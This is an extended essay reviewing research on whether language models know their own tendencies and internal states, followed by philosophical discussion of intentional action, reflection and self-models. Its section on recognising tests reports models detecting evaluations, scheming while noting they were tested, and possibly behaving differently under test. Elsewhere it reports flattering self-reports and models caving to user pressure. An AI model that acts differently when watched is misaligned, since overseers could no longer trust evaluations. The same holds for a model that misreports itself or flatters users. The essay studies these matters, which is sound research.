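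These models show no privileged access to their own tendencies by the standard that Nisbett and Wilson applied to people. A model's answers about itself fitted other models' behaviour (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly report a general theory of how AI assistants behave. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

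On some tests, models behaved so nearly alike that each had little to know about itself in particular. On other tests, almost all the reliable variation was specific to the model, but self-reports did badly there too. However, many of those tests involved long tasks, and a model may be unable to foresee how a long task will go. Recent, more capable models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

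Earlier results may have been more positive because the models had to predict something different. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to particular prompts, and each model predicted these features of its own answers better than other models trained on the same data did. A model can do this by working out its answer and then reporting a feature of it. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a general tendency is different, because no single computation contains the rate at which a model lies across many situations. People have the same problem with traits such as irritability, but they can remember how they behaved on other occasions.

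Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own past behaviour instead. This raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model that read the same records reached 0.28. They also fine-tuned four models, each on its own records. The fine-tuning improved self-prediction in narrow ways, but it also changed the models' behaviour, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before it.

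### Two definitions of introspection

The report about the elephant poem could have been an imitation of human reports, so Comșa and Shanahan also asked about sampling temperature, which people do not have. This setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. The user sets it, and the model has no direct access to it. When Comșa and Shanahan set it low and asked Gemini to estimate it, Gemini correctly answered that it was low, because its answers had been consistent and focused.

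They call this a minimal example of introspection. On their *lightweight definition*, a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Here, the temperature affected the wording of Gemini's answers, and Gemini used the wording to estimate the temperature. They assume it did this without conscious experience.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he then says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever helped cause it, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

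One proposal is that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is necessary because a researcher with full access to a model could find out almost anything about it, given enough computing power.

Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature test with four newer models, since the original versions of Gemini were no longer available. They asked for "factual" sentences, "crazy" sentences, or just sentences, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual one, whatever the real temperature was. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models judging from the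 same sentence, and neither did better than chance.

This is a problem even for the lightweight definition, which requires reports to be accurate. But even if the model had done better on the temperature test, it would be odd to call its report introspection. Comșa and Shanahan say their definition fits theories on which people understand themselves the same way they understand others. Carruthers holds such a theory, but he also thinks people have private evidence about themselves, such as inner speech. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence on the screen has only the evidence its reader has. The definition that requires privileged access therefore seems better. It also fits the practical reason for wanting models to introspect, which is to learn things an outsider could not easily find out.

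A test can involve a model's internal states without requiring privileged access to them. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the pattern of a model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. After seeing some labelled sentences, the model learned to predict the labels of new ones, and it seemed to do so by reading its own activations. But in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did at least as well. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

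### Injected concepts

A more direct approach is to change a model's activations and ask whether it notices. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with models made by Anthropic, his employer. To find the pattern for a concept such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything and, if so, what.

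Lindsey gives the example of a model that a researcher has stimulated so that it tends to say "love". If asked what it is thinking about, the model may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation makes it likely to end the sentence with that word. Lindsey therefore requires that the report be accurate, that the state cause it, that the model not infer the state by reading its own output, and that the report come from an internal representation *of* the state. This method asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, which makes it harder to succeed just by saying the stimulated word, but Lindsey accepts that success is only indirect evidence of such a representation.

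Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when concepts were injected at the best strength and place in the network. To succeed, it had to say that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported detecting an injected thought. Injecting concepts did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its reports.

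The failures were often strange. After he injected "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Even successful reports contained details he could not check, such as claims that a thought felt too intense, and he suspects the model may have made these up.

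In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before that answer, it tended to accept the word as intended. The conversation read the same in both cases, so the model's judgment depended on something a reader could not see. This is better evidence of privileged access than anything in the temperature tests. However, the judgment may not involve any idea of an intention, since the model could have been checking only whether the word fitted its earlier activations.

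### Whether models detect more than an anomaly

Singh and colleagues accept that the injection test requires privileged access. They object that whenever "my activations were tampered with" is true in Lindsey's experiment, "my current state is unusual" is also true, so a model could succeed by detecting only that something was odd. To separate the two, they added trials without any injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. This might make its state unusual, but nobody had tampered with its activations.

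The researchers could not use the version of Claude that Lindsey had tested, so they used models that anyone can download. Two of them, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, detected injections fairly often and rarely gave false alarms. But they often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Even when the researchers let them answer that someone had altered the *text*, the models could not reliably tell the two cases apart.

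This shows that these models' reports are not specifically about tampering, but it doesn't show that the models have no awareness of their internal states. A woman might notice that her mood is odd without knowing whether a drug or a sad film caused it, and she would still be introspecting. Singh and colleagues say that nothing in the reports requires introspection, because a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large would also detect injections. Such a rule would not be self-aware, just as a laptop is not self-aware when it dims its screen because the battery is low.

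If a model reliably named the injected concept, simple anomaly detection would be a less plausible explanation. Lindsey required models to name the concept, but Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models detect an anomaly without being able to identify its content. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise describes models as far better at detecting an injection than at identifying it, and adds that injections can make models more inclined to answer "yes". Injections did not have this effect on Claude Opus 4.1 in Lindsey's control test, so different models may succeed for different reasons.

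*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the parts of a model that detect anomalies also seem to help it report signals that arise inside it. If so, anomaly detection may be part of a more general ability to report internal signals rather than just an alarm. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning.

Researchers have also tested whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey found that when he told a model to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, its activations became more like the pattern for aquariums. But the instruction named the concept, so an outsider could have predicted the change. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) kept the target secret in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They told four models to repeat a fixed sentence 50 times and get the highest score they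 could. The score depended on a hidden feature of the models' activations, such as how positive they were. On sentences about films, the activations became more positive over time even when positivity lowered the score or the score was random. Across all the tests, the effects of the feedback were small and inconsistent.

This is good evidence that the models could not control their activations in this way, but weaker evidence that they cannot report them. A model might be able to report a state it cannot control, just as people can know that they are angry without being able to stop being angry.

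Singh and colleagues note that the dispute resembles the one about whether monkeys that decline a memory test are representing their own memories. The animal experiments could not show whether the monkeys represented their own states. With language models, researchers can inspect every step of the computation that leads to a report, so they may be able to find out whether a model represents its own states.

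### Recognising a test

A model's situation includes whether it is talking to a real user or taking a test. If it can tell which, and behaves better during tests, then tests will not show how it behaves with real users.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The researchers asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it was more likely to come from a live service or a test suite, and scored the transcript by how many answers pointed to a test. They calculated the probability that a model would score a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The newest model from each of three companies was that company's best, so models released since early 2026 may well do better.

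Some of this success depends on superficial features. All the models tested for this judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by other companies' models. The study also could not rule out that a model recognised a test and pretended not to.

A more basic limitation is that the questions are about a transcript. A model could classify a thousand transcripts correctly without noticing that someone is testing *it*, just as Oedipus could have judged correctly that somebody was in terrible trouble without realising that it was him. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) raises the related problem that asking a model afterwards does not reveal whether it recognised the test while answering.

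Some models remark unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed, and that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment (roughly, whether its aims and conduct are the ones its developers intended) because the model so often said it was being tested. These remarks probably understate how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

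It is less clear how much this recognition affects what models do. One group found that adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another group's finding that such remarks had little effect on behaviour. It also reports a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. A model might therefore be very good at telling tests from real use and still behave the same in both.

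## Whether deliberate action requires self-consciousness

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could act, or act for reasons, without being aware of herself. The answer depends on what counts as acting.

A hungry snake may put up with some pain to reach the only food nearby. This is goal-directed behaviour, because the snake adjusts what it does to get what it needs instead of pulling back from whatever hurts. An intentional action is something the agent means to do, such as picking up a glass of water. A deliberate action results from weighing reasons for and against it. Most intentional actions are not deliberate; people rarely weigh reasons before picking up a glass, for example.

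Goal-directed behaviour probably requires less self-consciousness than intentional or deliberate action. DeGrazia thinks it requires bodily self-awareness, but Cappelen and Dever's example of Robbie, a robot that fetches books using a map, suggests that some systems may not need even that. Nobody in this debate claims that a snake must know its own motives to pursue a goal, and the disputes are about intentional and deliberate action.

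### Knowing what one is doing

If someone asks a man why he is tapping his foot and he sincerely replies "I didn't know I was", he wasn't tapping it intentionally. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, built a theory of action on replies like this. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why are you doing that?" applies, when it is a request for a reason for acting. The question still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason", but not if the agent did not know she was doing the thing.

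An action has many descriptions, and the agent may know about it under only some of them. Anscombe imagines a man working a pump. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, filling a house's tank and, because the water contains poison, poisoning the people who live there. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes how a series of "Why?" questions puts these descriptions in order: he moves his arm to pump water, and he pumps water to fill the tank. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is pumping intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally. Even if he does know, he may not be poisoning them intentionally. He might say that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, and Anscombe denies that this answer gives a reason for poisoning people.

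Her case for self-knowledge in action has five steps:

1. Someone does a thing intentionally only if the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to it.
2. The question does not apply if she does not know that she is doing it.
3. So she knows that she is doing whatever she does intentionally.
4. She does not normally learn this by watching herself, because the movements she would see could belong to many different actions.
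5. So she knows what she is doing without observation.

In *Success and Knowledge in action*, Kneer illustrates the fourth step with a man tapping his foot. An observer could not tell whether he was keeping time with the music or sending a coded message to the tenant downstairs.

Anscombe calls this *practical knowledge*. She imagines a man buying things from a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket does not match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he did, but if it does not match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. Anscombe thinks an agent's knowledge of what she is doing is like the shopper's list, and calls it "the cause of what it understands". David Velleman called this idea "causally perverse and epistemically mysterious", but Kneer reports a more sympathetic reading by Richard Moran. On this reading, the knowledge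 makes the foot's movement the action that it is, rather than causing the movement, since a man who had no idea that he was sending a message would not be intentionally sending one.

Anscombe's imaginary "A"-users seem to have lacked practical knowledge, since they learned what they were doing by looking. *What am I and What am I doing?* argues that anyone who accepts her account of action must also accept her claim that "I" does not refer to anything. Even without that claim, a woman who knows without observation that she is pumping water does not need to find out *who* is pumping. If Anscombe is right, people are self-conscious whenever they act intentionally, but they need not know their motives. She allows that someone can answer the question "Why?" by saying "I don't know why I did it." For her, it is enough that the man who kept interrupting his colleague knew that he was interrupting,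 even if he was wrong about the reason.

### Ten copies and a base hit

Most philosophers reject the claim that intentional action requires knowledge, mainly because of an example from Donald Davidson. A man presses hard on a stack of paper and carbon sheets, hoping to make ten legible copies at once. He doubts that all ten will come out. If they do, Davidson says, he has certainly made ten copies intentionally, although he did not know, or even confidently believe, that he was doing so.

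Michael Thompson replied that the copier's success is like winning a lottery, and people do not win lotteries intentionally. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, give an example that avoids this reply. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols batted .359, a hit in about 36 per cent of his official turns at bat, compared with a major-league average of .263. He owed the difference to skill, so it would be odd to deny that he got many of those hits intentionally. But he failed almost two times in three, so he did not know mid-swing that he was getting a hit. The same is true of someone who intends to crack an egg without spilling any yolk and often fails. Shepherd and Carter conclude that intentional action tolerates a higher risk of failure than knowledge does.

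Kneer raises the further problem that there may be nothing yet for the agent to know. A pedestrian who turns back halfway was still crossing the street, but a swimmer who turns back after a few strokes was never crossing the Channel. While she is swimming, it is not settled whether she will get across, so it is hard to see how she could know that she is crossing. Kneer proposes that once she has arrived, people can truly say that she knew. This preserves Anscombe's claim, but it doesn't identify any difference between her state of mind during the swim and that of an equally confident swimmer who later gave up.

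These examples refute the claim that people always know they are succeeding, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that intentional action requires self-consciousness. The copier knows that he is pressing hard and trying to make ten copies, and Pujols knows that he is swinging at a ball. Davidson himself accepted that an agent always knows what he is doing under *some* description. Kneer thinks that claiming only this modest knowledge concedes too much to Anscombe's critics. That may be true for someone defending her whole theory, but to be self-conscious the copier only has to be aware of what he himself is doing.

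Animals are a harder case. Anscombe thought that a cat stalking a bird acts with an intention, although the cat cannot express any knowledge of what it is doing. Perhaps it has such knowledge anyway. Or perhaps only creatures that can answer the question "Why?" need this knowledge to act intentionally, in which case intentional action does not always require self-consciousness.

DeGrazia's view implies that the cat is aware of its intention. He argues, as he does about memories, that a conscious intention, if it were possible at all, would be useless to an animal that did not recognise it as an intention. Suppose a dog has a conscious thought of himself in the yard with his bone. If he can't tell whether this is a memory, a wish or an intention, the thought seems unlikely to get him to the bone. Since there is good evidence that some birds, rodents and primates plan ahead, DeGrazia concludes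 that they have some awareness of their own mental states.

But an intention may only need to have the right effects. The dog's intention makes him go to the door and his memory of yesterday does not. This difference could lie in how each state is connected to his movements, without anything in the dog identifying one of them as an intention. DeGrazia limits his claim to conscious intentions and sets aside unconscious dispositions to act. This makes it harder to show that animals have intentions in his sense, because most of the evidence is behaviour, which an unconscious disposition might also explain.

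### Standing back from a desire

Some philosophers think that self-consciousness matters most when people consider whether to act on a desire at all. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt compared drug addicts who all have the same craving. One hates it and wishes that it would not move him. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires moves him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Frankfurt's view as an account of what it is to be a person, and his reasoning leads to self-consciousness as follows:

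1. A person can want a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.
2. She can want this only if she is aware of the desire as her own.
3. Nobody is a person without the capacity for second-order volitions.
4. So every person is capable of self-consciousness.

This conclusion concerns persons, not deliberate action. Frankfurt accepted that a wanton can reason about how to get what he wants. A wanton addict could spend an hour comparing two dealers on price and risk, then choose one for good reasons. He would have weighed reasons for and against what he does without ever asking whether he should let the craving move him.

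Christine Korsgaard makes a stronger claim. She thinks that only self-conscious agents can act for reasons in the full sense, because other animals just do what their strongest desire makes them do. Her argument has four main steps:

1. An agent who is aware of a desire can ask whether to act on it.
2. Once she asks, the strength of the desire no longer settles what she will do. She experiences it "not as a force or a necessity but as a proposal".
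3. To accept or refuse the proposal, she has to decide whether the desire gives her a reason to act.
4. Acting deliberately is acting on such a decision, so it requires self-consciousness.

Korsgaard's argument explains well what people gain by noticing a desire. The man in the meeting has to notice that he is irritated before he can ask whether his irritation is a good reason to interrupt, and refuse to act on it if it is not. DeGrazia gives a more practical example, in which he faces a deadline for reviewing a manuscript, notices that he does not much want to do it, and so can take some exercise to make himself keener.

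The weak step is the last one, because people usually weigh features of the world, not their own desires. When Nina chooses between a large flat and a quiet one, she thinks about the rooms and the traffic. Her desire for quiet makes the traffic count against a flat, but she does not have to think about the desire. Korsgaard could reply that Nina is still *able* to ask whether quiet should matter so much to her. This seems true, and someone who could never ask such questions would have less control over her life. But then deliberate action requires at most a capacity to examine one's desires, which Nina may not use when she chooses a flat.

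### Reviewing one's own reasons

Tyler Burge makes a similar argument about belief. He is interested in *critical reasoning*, in which people recognise their reasons as reasons and check whether they are any good. Suppose a woman believes that a colleague stole some money, and then realises that she has only gossip to go on. Burge's argument can be applied to her like this:

1. To check her reasons, she must think about her own beliefs and what supports them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* puts it, she cannot start evaluating her reasons without knowing what they are.
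2. When she finds that a belief has no good support, this gives her an immediate reason to give it up.
3. It gives her that reason only if she recognises the belief as her own. If she learned merely that *somebody* believed this because of gossip, she would have nothing to change.
4. So critical reasoning requires self-consciousness.

The third step resembles Perry's point about the shopper with the torn sack. In Burge's words, the first-person concept "fixes the locus of responsibility". The argument seems sound, but partly because Burge defines critical reasoning as reasoning about one's own reasons. The argument doesn't settle how much deliberation is critical in this sense. A woman deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, may just look at the sky without thinking about her reasons.

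Hilary Kornblith objects that reflection is less important to rationality than Burge and other philosophers suppose. Animals respond to evidence by revising their beliefs, without reflecting on them. If a dog digs where he expects to find a bone and finds nothing, he will look somewhere else. The usual reply, from Shoemaker, is that only *some* rational changes of mind require self-knowledge, such as those that involve running another experiment to resolve an inconsistency. The dog changes his mind rationally without doing anything like this.

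Kornblith's other, more troubling objection is that if people's ordinary beliefs do not respond properly to reasons, it is unclear why adding beliefs *about* those beliefs would help. The new beliefs could be just as biased. Frankfurt faces the same difficulty, since a man may want ambition to move him only because his parents taught him to want this. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt puts more weight in later articles on whether an agent identifies *wholeheartedly* with some of his desires. But someone can be wholehearted about a desire that he would reject if he thought about it for longer.

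A defender of reflection can answer that a check does not have to be perfect to be useful. Proofreaders miss errors too, but they improve a text as long as they do not miss exactly the errors that its writer missed. Whether reflection improves people's decisions in the same way is an empirical question. The experiments on confabulation are not encouraging, since people who examined their reasons often came up with respectable ones that had not influenced them. Kornblith is therefore right that reflection doesn't guarantee rationality. But this is no objection to Burge's narrower claim, because a person who checks her reasons badly still has to be aware of them as hers.

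### Making sense to oneself

Velleman gives self-understanding a more basic role in action. In his book *Practical Reflection* (1989) he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly cannot remember why. He knows where he is, but he stops until he can work out what he is doing there. Velleman thinks that this reveals something about all full-blooded action:

1. People want to know what they are doing and to understand why they are doing it.
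2. They can satisfy this wish by doing what they already expect to do and would be able to explain.
3. So if someone expects to do something that makes sense to her, the expectation gives her an extra motive to do it and thereby tends to make itself true. Velleman thinks that this is what an intention is.
4. Behaviour is fully an agent's own action only if this wish for self-understanding helps to guide it.
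5. So full-blooded action requires an agent to have an idea of herself and her motives.

Kneer notes Rae Langton's objection that such an agent must take a leap of faith, because her belief that she will act comes before her evidence for it. Velleman can reply that the belief is safe because having it helps to make it true. A bigger worry is that an action can make perfect sense to someone who has no good reason for it. A man who thinks of himself as spiteful would find his own spiteful remark easy to understand, and the wish to make sense to himself might even encourage him to say it.

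Huckleberry Finn is a test case for both Velleman's and Korsgaard's views. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing, and he decides that he ought to turn Jim in. As Huck sets off to do it, Jim calls him the only friend he has. Huck then meets two men hunting for runaways and finds he can't tell them. He lies to protect Jim, and afterwards he despises himself for being weak.

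The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise because he acts for a good reason, even though he does not recognise it. During their journey he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him to act. If she is right, someone can act for a reason without endorsing it. Huck considered the impulse to protect Jim, rejected it, and then acted on it anyway. Korsgaard's theory seems to imply that the impulse overcame him and that he did not really act for a reason.

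Arpaly replies to the objection that Huck was merely squeamish, like a farmer who cannot bring himself to drown a kitten. She says it depends on what his reluctance responds to. Jim's trust and friendship affect him, and they are good reasons not to betray someone. This seems the better reading of the novel, and few people would deny having done the right thing while believing they were being foolish or weak.

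Velleman can accommodate the case more easily than Korsgaard. Huck explains his behavior to himself as that of a boy who was badly brought up. The explanation is wrong, but he finds it intelligible. But if false explanations are good enough, Velleman's theory requires only that agents have some story about themselves, not that they know why they act.

Huck is self-conscious the whole time, since he knows that he is lying to the men and is painfully aware that he is the one doing it. His lie is also not a deliberate action, because his deliberation favoured telling the truth. So the case is good evidence that people can act for reasons they fail to recognise, but not that they can deliberate without self-consciousness.

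### Influences nobody notices

John Doris generalises the worry about unrecognised causes in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015). His target is the view that people exercise agency only when accurate, self-conscious reflection directs what they do. He argues against it in roughly these steps:

1. On this view, someone is not exercising agency if what moves her is a cause that she would not accept as a reason.
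2. Experiments have revealed many such causes. No shopper would accept that a pair of stockings was worth choosing because it was on the right.
3. Nobody can be confident, about any particular action, that no such cause was at work.
4. So if the view were true, nobody could ever be confident that she was exercising agency.

Doris thinks that people plainly do exercise agency, so he rejects the view instead of accepting the conclusion.

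The first step is too strict. An irrelevant influence may settle a close choice without replacing a person's reasons. Position could decide which of four identical pairs of stockings a shopper took, but it would probably not make her buy a pair she thought was badly made. The flat-hunters Morris and colleagues studied could say fairly accurately what had mattered to them, which would be surprising if such influences usually decided what people did. The third step also seems to require more certainty than people need to be reasonably confident.

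Still, Doris is right that people can act deliberately without knowing everything that moves them. On his account, people exercise agency when their actions express their values, and they often achieve this by explaining themselves to each other, even if inaccurately. Suppose the man from the meeting says that he interrupted only because of the cost. If his colleagues believe him, he may have to support the next cheap plan, even if the same colleague proposes it. His false explanation then helps to govern what he does. Such an account does not require accurate self-knowledge, but it does require self-consciousness, since he can be held to his explanation only if he recognises it as his own.

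### Skilled and absorbed action

A pitch thrown at 90 miles an hour reaches the batter in less than half a second, so he has no time to weigh reasons. Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, argued that skilled people at their best respond directly to what a situation calls for, without thinking about themselves or what they are doing. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a fine baseball fielder who became unable to make easy throws to first base but could still make difficult ones that left him no time to think. Frankfurt (2005) similarly warns that the inner division that lets people supervise their own desires also damages their capacity for spontaneity.

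If somebody asked Pujols what he was doing as he left the batter's box, he could answer at once. As with Sartre's man counting cigarettes, the quick answer shows only that he was able to become aware of what he was doing, though defenders of Anscombe may take it as evidence that he knew all along. Absorbed action is therefore a problem for the view that each intentional action comes with a thought about oneself, but not for the view that agents must be *able* to have such thoughts.

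A capacity may make a difference to what an action is even when it is not being used, and people rely on such capacities all the time. A driver who is thinking about dinner is still in control of her car if she would notice ice on the road and slow down. Similarly, a batter who never thinks about his swing during a game may change it afterwards because he keeps missing, and he can do this only if he can think about how he himself has been swinging.

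### Answering for what one does

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, defends a capacity view of this kind and proposes it as a standard for artificial systems. He distinguishes the faint self-awareness that may accompany all experience from *reflective self-consciousness*, the ability to make up one's own mind and answer for the result. He objects to treating a self-conscious person as just an expert observer of her own mind. When she judges that a food truck is closed, she commits herself to a claim about the world, which she ought to withdraw if the window opens again. A cat that hears a tin opener expects food, but on Rousse's view it cannot ask whether the sound is good evidence of food.

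He lists six capacities that someone needs to be answerable for her beliefs. She must be able to follow the norms of human practices, such as ordering food. She must also form commitments about what is so, keep them over time, notice when they conflict with each other or with the evidence, revise them when they are mistaken, and explain all this to others when they ask. She does not have to do these things constantly. People mostly act without reflecting, and begin to reflect when something goes wrong or someone challenges them.

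Rousse extends this account from belief to action. Hunger does not depend on a person's opinion of it, but a wish to learn the drums may fade if she decides drumming isn't worthwhile. He thinks people have authority over desires like the second because they can shape them by considering what is good. When other desires take over, people can only make predictions about themselves, such as "I'm going to lose my temper."

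For artificial systems, he turns the account of belief into four requirements:

- The system stores the claims it makes as its own commitments and keeps them from one interaction to the next.
- It detects conflicts among these commitments, and between them and new evidence.
- It aims at getting things right for its own sake, and not merely at producing a satisfying reply.
- It revises a commitment during use because it has discovered a mistake, without waiting for developers to retrain it.

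Rousse thinks current language models clearly fail. They often abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objects, and training that rewards agreeable replies encourages this. They also usually lose what they learn during a conversation when it ends. If a model says "You are right, I was mistaken", he thinks it is giving a suitable response, not withdrawing a belief.

Some of these failures are matters of degree. People also give in to pressure when they are right, and developers could train a model to defend its answers or could give it a lasting record of what it has said. The requirement that a system care about the truth for its own sake is much harder to check. Rousse distinguishes a system that revises a claim because the claim was wrong from one that only changes its state in response to new input, but both might say and do the same things. Kornblith would ask why the dog that stops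 digging in the wrong place does not meet this requirement.

The requirements may also be stricter than necessary for deliberate action. A patient with severe amnesia can consider whether to have tea or coffee and choose tea for a reason, although he will have forgotten both the choice and the reason an hour later. His decision is deliberate even though he could not answer for it the next day.

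## Whether planning requires a self-model

A patient with amnesia who chooses tea over coffee does not have to think beyond the next few minutes. A planner has to think further ahead, and part of what happens later depends on the planner. A man who wants to catch a nine o'clock flight needs to know how fast he can walk with a heavy suitcase and whether he will get up when the alarm rings at five. He also has to realise that he himself is the passenger booked on that flight.

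A person planning a trip estimates his walking speed from a model of his body and its movements. He guesses how he will respond to his alarm from a model of his own future choices. To know that the booking is his, he needs to represent himself as himself. All three can be called a "self-model", so it is easy to argue that planning requires one of them and then draw a conclusion about another.

### Modelling one's body

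When a woman turns her eyes to the right, the image on her retina sweeps to the left, but the room doesn't seem to move. The usual explanation goes back to work that Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, and independently Roger Sperry, published in 1950:

1. Her brain sends a command to her eye muscles and keeps a copy of it.
2. It uses the copy to predict how the image will change. If the command turns her eyes 10 degrees to the right, the image should shift 10 degrees to the left.
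3. It compares this prediction with what actually happens.
4. It puts down any difference to the outside world. If the image of a cat shifts by 12 degrees, the cat accounts for the other 2.

If she presses gently on the side of her open eye, the room does seem to jump. Her finger has moved the eye without the usual command to the eye muscles, so her brain has no copy of a command from which to predict the change. The same mechanism may explain why people can't tickle themselves. In the 1990s Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and her colleagues had people stroke their own palms by controlling a robot, and the strokes felt more ticklish when the robot delayed them by a fraction of a second.

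Bodily agential self-awareness, in DeGrazia's sense, probably depends on such a comparison. But the comparison doesn't require a sophisticated mind. A cricket chirps loudly enough to interfere with its own hearing, and a copy of the chirping command briefly makes its auditory system less sensitive.

To plan a movement, an animal or machine has to predict its effects before making it. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, engineers at Cornell University, described a robot that could do this even though nobody had told it what shape it was. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. It worked out its shape as follows:

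1. The robot made a random movement and recorded how it tilted.
2. Its program produced 15 candidate models of a body that might have tilted in that way.
3. The program searched for the movement about which these models disagreed most, because the result would reveal most about which of them were wrong. The robot made that movement, and the program revised the models.
4. After 16 rounds, the program took the most accurate model, tried out ways of walking in simulation, and had the robot use the best one.

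The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot repeated the process, starting from its old model, detected that the leg was shorter, and found a different way to walk. In 30 runs, this method identified the correct body plan more often than methods that chose the same number of movements at random. The robot often travelled a different distance than its model predicted, but it consistently moved forward, which it did not do when it moved at random.

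A robot can also learn to walk, or to recover from damage, without any model of itself, but only by trial and error, which takes hundreds or thousands of physical attempts. It is hard to see how a robot could plan a new way of walking, though, without some way of predicting what its legs will do.

The model represents a body that happens to be the robot's own. The program could have used an identical model to represent another robot of the same design. The model is a *self*-model only because it helps choose commands for the body it describes.

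Thomas Metzinger thinks a self-model can explain why people experience being someone. In books from 1993 and 2003, he argues that nobody has ever been or had a self, and that the brain instead contains a model of the whole person. He calls this model *transparent* because people look through it, as through a clean window, and can't recognise it as a model. As a result, they experience their bodies and thoughts as theirs, the world as centred on them, and themselves as lasting through time. On this theory, an amputee who feels pain in a missing hand is experiencing a hand that exists only in the model.

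The robot's model is also transparent in a way, since the robot doesn't represent it *as* a model. Transparency therefore can't be enough for self-consciousness, and Metzinger also requires the model to be part of conscious experience. The robot planned a new way of walking, presumably without feeling anything, so even if Metzinger is right about how people come to feel that they are someone, his theory gives no reason to think that planning requires this feeling.

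### Predicting one's own choices

A planner can know exactly what her body can do and still be wrong about what she will choose to do. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, study one reason, *present bias*, which is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now. If someone asks people in February whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April, almost everyone will prefer the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most of them will want to put the work off.

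In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so missing them costs 3, 5, 8 and 13. The report is worth the same whenever it is finished, so only these costs matter. Imagine three people in this position:

- Tess has no present bias and gives every cost its full weight.
- Neil counts today's cost in full and later costs at half. He wrongly expects to have no present bias in future.
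- Sophie has the same bias as Neil but knows that she will still have it.

Tess writes the report in week 1, at a cost of 3.

Neil compares a cost of 3 today with half of 5, which is 2.5, and decides to write the report next week. In week 2 he compares 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and puts it off again. In week 3 he compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and puts it off again. In week 4 he has to write it, and he misses the best film.

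Sophie reasons backwards. If she gets to week 3 without having written the report, she will compare a loss of 8 with 6.5 (half of 13), as Neil does, and leave it until week 4. In week 2 she will therefore be choosing between a loss of 5 that day and the same 6.5, so she will write the report then. Knowing this, she puts it off in week 1, because half of 5 is less than 3, and she loses 5 when she writes it in week 2. Neil and Sophie know the same things about the films, so he loses 8 more than she does only because he is wrong about himself.

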